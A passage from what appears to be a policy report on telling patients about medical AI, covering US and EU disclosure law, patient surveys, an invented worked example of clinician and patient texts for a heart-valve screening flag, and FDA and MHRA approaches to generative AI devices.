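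Consent law is also limited in practice because it applies only when a patient agrees to a test or treatment. To win damages, the patient must usually show that a prudent person would have decided differently with the missing information. The man whose lung scan the software marked before a radiologist and a surgeon both recommended an operation would have to show that a prudent person would have refused it on learning that software had marked the lump first. He would probably lose, because both doctors had agreed with the software.

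The patient is entitled to some explanation, because the surgeon must tell him what the lump may be and what the operation could achieve. That covers much of what the software's result means for him, but not how often the software is wrong or why it marked that spot.

### State disclosure laws

Tanner reports that US state legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July. These laws can differ in how they treat a tested patient, as they do in California and Texas.

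#### California

California's AB 3030 has been in force since January 2025, and the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed it as current law in August 2026. The text is available in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024). It applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. The message must carry a disclaimer that AI generated it, and clear instructions for reaching a human. The position of the disclaimer depends on the medium:

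- a letter or email must have it at the top;
- an online chat or a video must display it throughout;
- a recorded or synthetic voice must give it at the start and the end.

The law exempts messages about appointments or bills. It also exempts any message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed, which greatly narrows its scope. If a doctor reads and approves an AI-written summary of a patient's blood test, no one has to tell the patient that AI wrote it.

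Some evidence supports trusting review. Radiology Partners, a large radiology practice, evaluated an AI tool that drafts the summary of findings in a scan report. MedTech Dive reports that 4.8% of the drafts contained a clinically significant error, compared with 1% of the versions a radiologist had edited, a reduction of about four fifths. Nina Kottler, who helps lead the practice's work on AI, stressed that reviewers need training in the kinds of error such tools make. AB 3030 requires only that a provider read and review the message, and sets no standard for how careful the review must be.

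AB 3030 does nothing for most tested patients. The program that marked the man's lung scan does not generate messages to patients, so he gets no notice. Where the law applies, it requires a notice but not an explanation of the result.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* explains that SB 503 will require developers to give hospitals and clinics a statement of a decision-support system's intended uses and known risks, with summaries of its training data and testing. The law firm expects health care providers to welcome this because developers are generally unwilling to supply such documents. AB 1979 will require facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment. Both laws could improve what a doctor knows, but they address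 providers and developers, so a patient would benefit only if the doctor passed the information on.

California Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026), which was vetoed, might have gone a little further. Its April version would have required facilities to give information to any professional "or other person" using a decision-support system or viewing its output. Read literally, that wording could have included a patient whose cardiologist showed her a colour map of her arteries. The governor objected to another part of the bill, on protecting staff from retaliation. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he did not want the state's Labor Commissioner to decide questions about clinical standards.

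#### Texas

In Texas, the practitioner would have to tell the man with the lung scan about the AI. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to disclose this to the patient and to review all records created with AI. The review does not remove the duty to tell the patient, as a provider's review can in California.

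The statute prescribes no wording or deadline for the disclosure, makes no exception for minor tools, and does not require an explanation. Writing for the Texas Medical Association, Pierce (2025) notes in *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* that the law leaves open how to disclose. A doctor could describe how the software contributed, or the clinic could add one line about AI to its registration form. Civil penalties are up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a deliberate one, and a provider that breaks the law three or more times can lose its licence.

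A second Texas law, HB 149, has applied since January 2026. The relevant section of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) requires the provider to disclose if AI is used "in relation to health care service or treatment". The provider must do this by the day the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The disclosure must be in plain language with no deceptive design, and can be made through a link to a web page.

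Lawyers disagree about how far HB 149 reaches, because its drafters borrowed the content of the notice from a rule about chatbots. Providers must tell patients that they are "interacting with" an AI system, which does not describe a patient being scanned. Pierce reads the law as covering patients who interact with AI. Arnall Golden Gregory writes in *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* that it could affect virtually any AI system used in care. Reed Smith calls the language "clunky" and expects the state to require disclosure that consumers are interacting with AI.

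Patients cannot sue under HB 149. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, though licensing agencies can impose further sanctions. A provider has 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can bring an action. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the provider could have corrected but did not, and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that cannot be corrected. A clinic can easily avoid these penalties by giving every new patient the same disclosure link.

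### Notice and explanation in the EU

European patients have what looks like a stronger set of rights, but most of them do not reach ordinary medical devices.

#### The AI Act

Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires a deployer to inform people when it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them, or to help make them. If a decision based on such a system's output significantly affects someone, and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 86 entitles them to request a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

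Both articles apply only to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. Medical devices are normally high-risk because they are regulated products, not because Annex III lists them, so neither article requires a hospital to tell a woman that software read her mammogram.

The main medical use in Annex III is the triage of emergency patients. If a hospital uses software to sort people arriving at the emergency department by urgency, it will have to tell them so. A patient with a burst appendix who waits five hours because the software ranked him low could also ask what part it played. It is less clear whether stroke software that reorders a radiologist's queue counts as emergency patient triage, because it sets priorities among emergency patients but sorts their scans rather than the patients themselves.

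Annex III also covers some decisions about eligibility for public health services and the pricing of health insurance, but these decisions rarely involve a medical device. The duties for the listed uses start only in December 2027, so Article 86 is unlikely to help many patients before then.

#### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not a product is a medical device. Article 15 lets patients obtain a copy of their personal data, including data in their medical records. This covers any risk score that the hospital has stored about them. Patients who see the score learn that one was calculated, but the score alone does not explain the result.

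Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives patients a stronger right when Article 22 covers an automated decision. The hospital must then disclose that the decision was automated and give meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Article 22 generally prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent, and it sets tighter rules for decisions based on health data.

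The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what "meaningful information" requires in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not. If the company claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the competing interests.

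Explaining how a different input would have changed the output would suit some medical software. A patient might learn that the program would have put her in a lower risk group if her kidney test had been normal, and she could then check whether the test result was hers. This works less well for a scan, because nobody can do much with knowing that different pixels would have produced a different answer.

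The larger obstacle is the word "solely". A radiologist who looks at the scan and decides for herself has made a human decision, so the patient has no right to the explanation. In its earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, in 2023, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on it when deciding what to do. A patient could argue that the same applies when a clinician nearly always adopts the software's output. But both cases concerned credit, and a hospital would answer that its doctors examine patients and consider other tests.

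Although the triage tool has a modest role, it may come closest to falling under Article 22, because no person decides where each scan goes in the queue. If the automatic ranking delays a stroke patient's treatment long enough to leave them disabled, its effect is significant. The hospital could respond that the tool decides only the order of work and that a radiologist reads every scan.

| Rule | When it applies | Notice that AI was used | Explanation of the result |
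|---|---|---|---|
| Learned intermediary doctrine (US) | Prescription drugs and many devices | No | No |
| Informed consent (US) | Decisions about care | Only if material, which is disputed | What the findings mean for the decision, but not why the device produced its output |
| California AB 3030 | Unreviewed clinical messages from generative AI | Yes | No |
| Texas SB 1188 | Diagnostic use by a practitioner | Yes | No |
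| Texas HB 149 | Use in health care, possibly only where the patient interacts with AI | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Annex III uses, including emergency triage | Yes, from December 2027 | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Harmful decisions based on most Annex III systems | As part of the explanation | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Yes | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data |

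### What patients want to know

Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026, and 72% said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI in their care. The share who thought a provider should tell them ranged from 81% for analysing scans to 56% for scheduling an appointment, with 72% for taking notes.

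Only 16% of respondents said that a provider had used AI in their care, while 37% said none had and 46% were unsure. Among the 16%, fewer than a quarter thought they understood very well how the provider had used it. More than half of all respondents felt they had little or no say in the use of AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say.

*Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) compares the 16% with an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians reported using AI. The gap is real but smaller than it looks, because the 81% includes 9% who were not sure which of the 17 listed uses applied to their practice, and doctors who use AI do not use it on every patient.

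Surveys like Pew's do not ask people to give anything up in return for the information, so the more than half who want to be told that software booked their appointment may be expressing a general preference for openness rather than a wish to read another notice. The results also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey that Mello and colleagues cite, 63% said it was "very true" that they would want notification, while a patient advocate told FDA's advisers in 2024 that the figure was about 91%.

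#### How disclosure affects trust

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, gave 2,280 people in two studies the same medical advice, labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with an AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI, even alongside a doctor, but they did not find it harder to understand.

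Cavalier and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, found a much milder reaction. They asked 1,455 members of a patient panel at Duke Health, in North Carolina, to rate replies to patients' messages. Participants preferred AI-drafted replies by about 0.3 points on a five-point satisfaction scale, and learning that AI was the author lowered their satisfaction by only about 0.1 points.

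Both studies used imaginary situations and written advice, so they are a limited guide to how patients react to an AI finding on their own scan. Neither tested whether a notice helped people understand a result or spot an error. There is therefore little evidence that disclosure improves patients' understanding, although this is one of the main reasons for requiring disclosure.

#### A patient's testimony to FDA's advisers

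Grace Cordovano, founder of the patient advocacy group Enlightening Results, described one example of a patient notice at the first meeting of FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, in November 2024. A mammogram report mentioned "enhanced breast cancer detection software". The report was normal but listed several benign findings. She called the imaging centre to ask where these had come from and whether she could have a copy of the mammogram without the AI applied. The centre told her that it did not do that, MedTech Dive reported. A month later, she received a letter saying that she needed an MRI.

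Cordovano told the committee that patients were "at a complete disadvantage" and that FDA should recognise them as end users of generative AI devices. The committee recommended telling patients how such a device contributed to their care and what information it used. This would tell patients much more than the notice Texas requires. But the advice concerned generative AI, and FDA had authorised no such device at the time, so it probably would not have applied to Cordovano's mammogram software.

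Her centre had given some form of notice, which prompted her to ask. But nobody there could tell her whether the software had produced the findings, whether a radiologist agreed with them, or why a normal result led to an MRI.

### Whether tiered disclosure short-changes patients

Patients receive no information about most AI devices that clinicians use, and often do not know that there is any to ask for. Giving a patient less technical detail than her radiologist would be easy to defend, since she has no use for a confidence interval on a subgroup of Pacific Islanders unless it applies to her. The EU's summary for implants takes this approach, with one part for clinicians and a simpler one for patients.

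Critics consider this arrangement paternalistic. O'Hern wrote in *Perez* that the learned intermediary doctrine dates from a time when law and medicine assumed that the "doctor knows best". The experiments on trust strengthen this criticism. If patients would think less of advice after learning that AI contributed to it, then the AI's involvement matters to them, and the fact that they might object is a poor reason not to tell them. A hospital that expects an unfounded objection can explain why it trusts the software.

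Patients who aren't told about the AI also lose a chance to catch mistakes. Without knowing about it, a patient can still tell her doctor that an old scar explains the shadow on her scan, or that her record contains someone else's blood test, and she can ask for a second opinion. But if the second hospital runs the same program, its radiologist may see the same misleading mark, and the patient will believe that two independent readers agreed. Only someone who knows which software the first hospital used can avoid this.

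Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, however, reports the view of Mello and colleagues that disclosing every tool is impractical and may overwhelm patients and erode their trust. In a single hospital visit, a patient might encounter an ECG reader, a sepsis alert, a scan triage program, a note-taking tool and an AI-drafted message. Five notices would leave less time to discuss her condition. Kusterbeck reports a similar concern that long consent processes confuse patients and make them anxious.

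Patients may not read the notices. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* describes the forms that patients sign on arrival, which are so long and complex that few read or understand them. A patient who objects can usually only go elsewhere. A clinic can easily add "this clinic may use artificial intelligence" to these forms. That sentence can satisfy a disclosure law and protect the clinic, but the patient does not learn from it whether AI affected her own result.

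This objection is convincing against blanket notices, but it does not justify failing to tell patients about a device that shaped an important diagnosis. Mello and colleagues propose a framework that focuses on tools a human oversees. Under it, what patients should be told depends on the risk that an error will physically harm them and on whether they could act on the information. When the risk is high and patients have a real choice, the hospital should ask for their consent. In other cases notice may be enough, and the hospital may not need to tell patients about a low-risk tool they could not avoid.

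The framework gives sensible answers at the extremes. A patient choosing between an operation guided by AI and a conventional one should be told about the AI, while patients don't need a form about software that removes noise from an X-ray. The harder case is a risky tool that patients cannot refuse, such as a sepsis alarm that runs on every bed in the ward. Asking for consent would be a pretence, but hospitals decide whether patients can refuse, so a hospital that offers no alternative could use its own policy to justify telling patients less. Knowing about the tool can also be useful afterwards, when a patient or her family wants to find out why treatment came late.

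In that case, it would help if the hospital recorded in the patient's report which device it used, what the device found and whether a clinician agreed. This would take little effort and no extra forms, and staff could answer questions about the entry. Patients who did not care would spend only a few seconds reading it. Someone in Cordovano's position could find out where the extra findings came from, and a doctor giving a second opinion could check whether her own hospital uses the same program.

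## One result written for a clinician and for a patient

The following example and all its figures are invented. A general practice screens patients over 70 for aortic stenosis, in which a heart valve stiffens and narrows. A nurse records each patient's heart sounds, and AI software flags recordings that suggest the disease. The practice wants two short texts about a positive result, one for the doctor and one for the patient.

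### What a flag means in two places

The software's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. At the practice, 50 of every 1,000 people screened have the disease. A cardiology clinic runs the same software on people whose doctors already suspect a valve problem, and 300 of every 1,000 of them have the disease.

| Of 1,000 people tested | General practice | Referral clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 45 | 270 |
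| Healthy and flagged | 95 | 70 |
| Ill and missed | 5 | 30 |
| Healthy and not flagged | 855 | 630 |
| Positive results that are right | 45 of 140 (32%) | 270 of 340 (79%) |
| Negative results that are wrong | 5 of 860 (0.6%) | 30 of 660 (4.5%) |

About one flag in three is correct at the practice, compared with about four in five at the clinic. But a negative result is wrong nearly eight times as often at the clinic as at the practice.

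With real tests, the share of positive results that are right can vary even more. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) cites calculations by Germany's public health institute for a rapid COVID-19 test. If 5 in 10,000 people were infected, 2% of positive results would be right, and if 1,000 in 10,000 were infected, 81.6% would be.

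A doctor can adapt the result to another group with one multiplication. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, here 90% ÷ 10% = 9. Before the test, the odds that a patient at the practice is ill are 50 to 950. Multiplying the first number by 9 gives 450 to 950, or 45 to 95, as in the table. This method is convenient but hard to follow without training. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) tested both formats on 329 medical and psychology students. Only 22% worked out what a positive result meant from odds and likelihood ratios, compared with 36% from counts. The method therefore belongs in the manual rather than in the text about a result.

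The practice also has to estimate how common the disease is among its own patients. A flag would be right 22% of the time if 30 in 1,000 patients had the disease, and 44% of the time if 80 in 1,000 did. The software's training data are a poor source for this estimate, because the disease may be far more common in them than among the practice's patients. In an experiment reported in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 lay people used a simulated tool to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart. When the tool had learned from data with too many dengue cases, participants found it harder to judge when to rely on it. The tool's bias and the participants' tendency to overlook each disease's prevalence reinforced each other.

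### The two texts

For the doctor:

> Software flagged this patient's heart sounds for possible aortic stenosis. Assuming 5% prevalence, the flag's positive predictive value at this practice is 32% (45 of 140 flags); sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The software flagged a murmur between the first and second heart sounds, which is marked on the recording. Please listen to it, because background noise can also cause a flag. The next step is referral for a heart ultrasound, urgently if the patient has fainted or has chest pain or breathlessness on exertion. Stenosis should not be diagnosed, or medication changed, on this result alone. In patients with atrial fibrillation, sensitivity was 75% (30 of 40 cases, 95% confidence interval 60–86%). Anyone with symptoms should be referred, even after a negative result. The manufacturer's clinical helpline takes questions about the software.

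For the patient:

> Your heart check picked up a sound that can come from a stiff heart valve. You may not have valve disease. Of every 100 people at our practice who get this result, about 30 have it and about 70 do not. An ultrasound scan of your heart will show whether you have it. We will phone you this week to book it. Until then, keep taking your usual medicines. Call an ambulance if you faint or have bad chest pain. Phone us the same day if you get more out of breath than usual. Software checked the recording. It can miss valve disease, especially in people with an irregular heartbeat, so tell us about these symptoms even if a later heart check finds nothing. If you have questions, phone our heart nurse on the practice's number.

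### Percentages or counts

The doctor gets sensitivity and specificity as percentages so that she can compare products or redo the calculation for another group. She also gets the positive predictive value, because doctors often work it out wrongly. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes 24 experienced physicians who had all the figures for a bowel cancer test and were asked how likely cancer was after a positive result. Their answers ranged from 1% to 99%, and the right answer was about 5%. Hefter and colleagues gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight such problems in percentages, and 65% to 93% of the answers to each problem were wrong. The physicians did not do significantly better than the students on a score that combined accuracy with confidence, and participants were often confident in their wrong answers.

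People do better with natural frequencies, which are counts from a single group, divided step by step. For example, of 1,000 people, 50 are ill, and the software flags 45 of those 50. When another 24 physicians got the bowel cancer figures in this form, 16 found the answer. Training helps too. According to *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, 21% of 160 gynaecologists could interpret a positive mammogram before they learned to translate percentages into natural frequencies, and 87% could afterwards.

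A practice cannot train every patient, though, and without training most people still get the wrong answer from natural frequencies. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which 24% of participants solved such problems with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. Many of those who failed in Weber and colleagues' own study had turned the counts back into percentages. Schulz and colleagues found that the most common mistake with natural frequencies was to give the sensitivity as the answer. A patient at the invented practice who made this mistake would think she had a 90% chance of being ill.

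It is safer to do the sum for the patient. In *Bayesian versus diagnostic information in physician-patient communication*, Brose, Binder and colleagues (2023) showed 109 people videos of a doctor explaining test results in counts. When the doctor gave the number of people with the disease, the number of those who test positive and the number of false positives, 10% of participants could state what a positive result meant. When the doctor gave the number of positive results and how many of those people had the disease, 72% could. The advantage of this second wording is that participants only had to remember two numbers. Their average age was 29 and younger people did better, so patients over 70 might find even this version harder. Adding a diagram of all the counts raised the 10% to 37% but lowered the 72% to 61%.

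The finished figure should also apply to people like the reader. Navarrete, Correia and colleagues (2015), in *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?*, criticise a brochure for a prenatal test that advertises detection rates of up to 99% and false positive rates as low as 0.1%. By their calculation, a positive result would be right 55% of the time for Down syndrome but only 6% for trisomy 13, a much rarer condition. They recommend telling people how trustworthy a result is for their own risk group, so the patient's text refers to "people at our practice who get this result".

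Whether to write "30 of every 100" or "30%" matters less than people often suppose. PIF, the UK's Patient Information Forum, recommends counts, as does the systematic review *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* (2024). But Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, found conflicting results on which format people identify or remember better when reading a single probability. Some of the confusion comes from the term "natural frequencies". Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, explains that a review and a journal article reached opposite conclusions because they defined it differently. The strong results come from problems in which people have to combine several figures, which a patient reading a single result doesn't have to do.

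Counts are still the better choice here, mainly because the writer has to specify which 100 people they describe. According to *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, counts and percentages are both acceptable if the group is named, but "the chance is 10%" is not, because the group is missing.

"One in three" would be shorter, but it could make the risk seem bigger. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) reports that people tend to see "1 in 100" as a bigger risk than "1%". *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025), which compared 316 papers with existing advice, found strong evidence against using words such as "likely" for a probability and strong support for icon arrays. The practice could therefore add a picture of 100 small figures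 with 30 coloured in.

### Reasons, next steps, uncertainty and questions

The doctor gets a reason for the flag because she can check it. If she plays the marked section and hears a chair scraping, she has reason to doubt the flag, even though the mark does not prove what the software relied on. The patient cannot judge a murmur, so she is told only what kind of sound it was and that software was involved, so that she can ask about it.

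Most of the patient's text is about what to do. In *Do women with a history of breast cancer recommend risk-based breast cancer*, an interview study, most participants found the recommendations and practical steps in a draft risk report useful, but some thought the report was too wordy to read. Only the patient's text includes the instruction to keep taking medicines, because she is the one who might stop. The doctor's text has a corresponding warning against changing medication based on this result.

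Both texts have to convey two uncertainties. The first is whether the patient is ill, which both express as a number. The second is how accurate that number is, since it depends on an estimate of how common the disease is. The doctor's text states this assumption, while the patient's text uses the word "about" and rounds 32 to 30. The rounding is consistent with the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, which advises against implying more precision than the evidence justifies. Only the doctor's text gives the confidence interval, because Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues conclude that researchers still know too little about how to explain such uncertainty to patients.

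The patient needs someone who can answer questions, because about 70 of every 100 people who get this letter will worry about a disease they do not have. According to *How do women experience a false-positive test result from breast screening?*, a review of interview studies, women responded well to clear, thorough explanations and the chance to ask questions. GPs in *Balancing efficiency and misinterpretation* stressed the value of discussing possible results early on, so the nurse could mention before the recording that most flags are false alarms.

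### A group in which the software works less well

The software found only 30 of 40 cases in people with atrial fibrillation. If the disease and false alarms are as common in this group as overall, a positive result is only slightly less reliable, with a flag being right 28% of the time instead of 32%. Negative results are affected more. Among 1,000 such people, the software would miss 12 or 13 cases instead of 5, so about 14 in every 1,000 negative results would be wrong instead of 6. Because this estimate is based on only 40 cases, the true number of wrong results per 1,000 negatives could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 23.

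Both texts include the limitation because a patient whose ultrasound is normal will return for another heart check. The practice should repeat the limitation in the letter for people with a negative result. A British letter about normal cervical smears, quoted in *Psychological costs of inadequate cervical smear test results*, similarly warns that the test "is not infallible" and asks women to contact their doctor about unusual bleeding or other worrying symptoms. The heart letter can be more exact because the practice knows which patients are more likely to have a missed case.

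Suppose the practice drops the limitation from the patient's version to save space. Two years later, a woman with atrial fibrillation has a negative result. She gets out of breath on the stairs, remembers that her heart check was fine and blames her age. Her doctor's text says to refer anyone with symptoms, but the doctor does not know she has any. Only she can connect her breathlessness with the limitation, and she has not been told about it.

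It is hard to say how many people would make this mistake. *Introducing a low-risk breast screening pathway into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* cites a study in which half of the people who had tested negative in cystic fibrosis carrier screening believed three years later that they had no risk of being carriers. It also cites a review that found no strong link between negative cancer screening results and false reassurance. Careful wording does not prevent every error. In *‘Immunity Passports’ for SARS-CoV-2*, 1,204 people in the UK read that a coronavirus antibody result meant a lower risk of future infection, and 14.5% took it to mean no risk. Still, the limitation and accompanying advice are worth including, because they take up only about 30 words and a missed case of severe valve disease can be fatal.

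### Checking that the texts agree

The doctor's text can contain more detail than the patient's, but neither should lead its reader to believe something that the other contradicts. To check this, the practice can write down what each reader is likely to believe about five things:

1. whether the patient is ill;
2. how likely that is;
3. what should happen next;
4. what a negative result would mean;
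5. for whom the software works less well.

The next step is to look for anything in the other text that makes one of those beliefs false. Leaving out the confidence interval passes this check because the omission won't give any patient a false belief. Rounding 32 to 30 also passes.

The following patient text is friendly, short and easy to read, but it fails:

> Our AI heart check is 90% accurate, and it has found signs of valve disease. We are referring you to a specialist for treatment. If a later check is normal, your valves are healthy.

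| Patient's text | What she will probably believe | Doctor's text |
|---|---|---|
| "90% accurate" | I am 90% likely to have the disease | 32% |
| "for treatment" | My doctors have made a diagnosis | Do not diagnose on this result alone |
| "your valves are healthy" | I can ignore breathlessness after a normal check | Refer anyone with symptoms, even after a negative result |

The accuracy claim is literally true, since the software is right about 900 of every 1,000 people at the practice, so the check has to compare beliefs as well as facts. Companies do publish misleading texts about tests. *Information given by websites selling home self-sampling COVID-19 tests* found that UK websites gave incomplete and sometimes misleading information about accuracy and results, and that a few encouraged unsafe behaviour.

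A manufacturer that supplied such a text in the EU could also break the law. *Article 7 Claims*, part of the Medical Device Regulation, covers labelling, instructions and advertising, and treats failing to inform the user or patient of a likely risk as misleading them. It is less clear whether the rule would apply to a letter the practice wrote itself.

The error can be in the doctor's text. If the manufacturer tested the software only at referral clinics and printed a positive predictive value of 79%, the doctor might tell a patient that she probably has the disease, while her letter says that most people with her result do not have it. The practice would have to correct the doctor's figure. It would also have to test both texts on real readers, because the check relies on the writer's guess about what readers will believe.

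## Whether the approach works for other AI systems and users

The invented general practice could write two good texts about a flagged heart recording because it knew who would read each one and had accuracy figures for exactly this use. The software also did only one job, so there was only one kind of result to explain. Results reached the patient through a doctor, who could catch a mistake. Many real devices also have an outside check, because FDA or a notified body sees their labelling before sale.

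Many devices do not meet all five conditions. A consumer heart-rhythm app has no professional between it and the user, and a company with one authorised genetic risk test can sell others without premarket review. The more conditions a system fails, the harder it is to write anything both true and useful for a particular reader. Generative AI in medicine, general-purpose models and credit scoring each fail in a different way.

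### Generative AI in medicine

Generative AI produces new text or images instead of choosing from a short list of outputs. One medical chatbot could answer a cardiologist's question about a drug interaction and a patient's question about her swollen ankles. Its maker cannot explain every output in a manual, because nobody knows in advance what the outputs will be.

FDA has little experience with devices that use generative AI. In September 2026, MedTech Dive quoted a government spokesperson saying that the agency had not yet authorised any. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a product from the company UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, as having a language-model function that works under a clinician's supervision. The discrepancy may only reflect different definitions of a generative AI device. According to Innolitics, a consultancy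 that prepares FDA applications, UpDoc's product converses with the patient but follows a fixed underlying protocol. That design keeps the product's purpose narrow, so a manufacturer can write instructions for it in much the usual way.

#### Purposes that drift

The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and officials work through regulatory problems using real products. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records a February 2026 meeting about the intended purpose of products that use large language models. It reports the delegates' views, not the regulator's policy.

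One product was Nu, a health coach that the company Numan offers as a wellness tool. Numan plans to let it explain customers' blood test results, and the delegates thought that it might become a medical device once it interpreted an individual's medical data. The other, TORTUS, turns a recorded consultation into clinical notes. It is registered in the lowest risk class, and could move to a higher one if it began to support diagnosis. Either product might move into a stricter regulatory category without its maker changing the instructions, because a language model can offer a diagnosis that nobody designed it to give. The instructions would then no longer describe the product accurately.

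The delegates thought the wording of an output could help settle whether a product is a device. "You have this disease" sounded to them like medical advice, but "You may have this disease" did not. This distinction is doubtful for lay readers. MHRA notes that an indicative diagnosis may be enough for a device to count as providing direct diagnosis when the user is a lay person. For example, a man with chest pain who reads that he "may" have heartburn may well act on that and go back to bed instead of seeking help.

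Delegates also suspected that lay users would not notice when a product was working outside the purpose its maker had tested it for. They suggested that clinicians and the health service could act as "smoke detectors". But clinicians can only detect a problem if the patient comes to see them, and people who have been falsely reassured often won't.

The delegates were unimpressed by disclaimers and preferred technical guardrails, such as limiting answers to predefined uses or switching off diagnostic outputs. The international risk standard also ranks such guardrails above disclaimers. But the delegates noted that people who find a regulated product too restrictive may turn to an ordinary chatbot that answers everything.

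#### FDA's two axes of risk

FDA published its early thinking in a discussion paper on August 18, 2026. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA web page introducing it, stresses that the paper is not guidance, does not propose a policy change, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) places each function of a product on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, which has four levels: information that does not direct the user, information that directs an action, action under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

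Innolitics reports examples in which FDA gives a low rank to advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash and a high rank to advice on whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department, although the product only supplies words in both cases. Among autonomous functions, FDA ranks prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat below ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. FDA is also stricter about disclaimers than the delegates were about the word "may". In its view, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an output that directs action any less directive.

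A single conversation can move along the first axis. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a tool may start with general information and become more directive as the exchange goes on. Someone might ask what causes headaches and, ten messages later, be told there is no need to go to hospital, advice that needs a much stronger warning than the first answer did.

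In the paper, FDA also considers whether functions for patients carry different or greater risks than functions for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable. It also asks whether the risks differ between generalists and specialists. Under labelling law, the intended reader already affects how a manufacturer should write. Here the reader would also affect how much evidence the manufacturer needs.

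That seems right in principle, but the difference between clinicians and patients may be smaller than it looks. In the experiments on explanations, trained clinicians often followed wrong outputs too. Their advantage is mostly that they have other information about the patient, and it shrinks when they use a chatbot to learn about a field outside their own.

It is less clear which axis of the grid the reader affects. Innolitics expects FDA to move some patient-facing functions up the consequences axis. But Lenz compares the two axes with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, and by that comparison the reader mainly affects probability. A nurse is more likely than a patient to stop a wrong insulin dose, but the dose does the same damage if it is given. The choice of axis therefore matters to a company that adds a nurse to check the advice.

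#### Checking samples instead of the text

Regulators cannot approve a product's sentences before it writes them, so FDA is considering an approach similar to how medicine assesses trainee doctors. The manufacturer would test the finished product on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases, and then confirm its performance in more realistic conditions. It might run the product silently alongside real care, or have trained actors play patients.

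Innolitics lists ten proposed elements for the benchmarks. Several cover what labelling covers for an ordinary device, including staying within the product's scope, recognising uncertainty, communicating at the reader's level of health literacy, and working equally well for people with different dialects and reading ability. The benchmarks would check how the product generally writes, rather than a single document.

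If reviewers read 3,000 test conversations and find no dangerous advice, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 in every million conversations. The MHRA delegates made the same point about scale in general terms. Trained actors are also a poor test of understanding because they have learned the case they are playing and have nothing at stake, so a manufacturer would still have to test the product with untrained members of the public.

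FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, partly because a study before launch tests only one version of the model and can bankrupt a small company. The argument has some merit for a product that keeps changing. But the first patients would face the extra uncertainty, so the labelling should at least tell them, or their doctors, how much of the evidence has yet to be collected.

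#### Files on the underlying model

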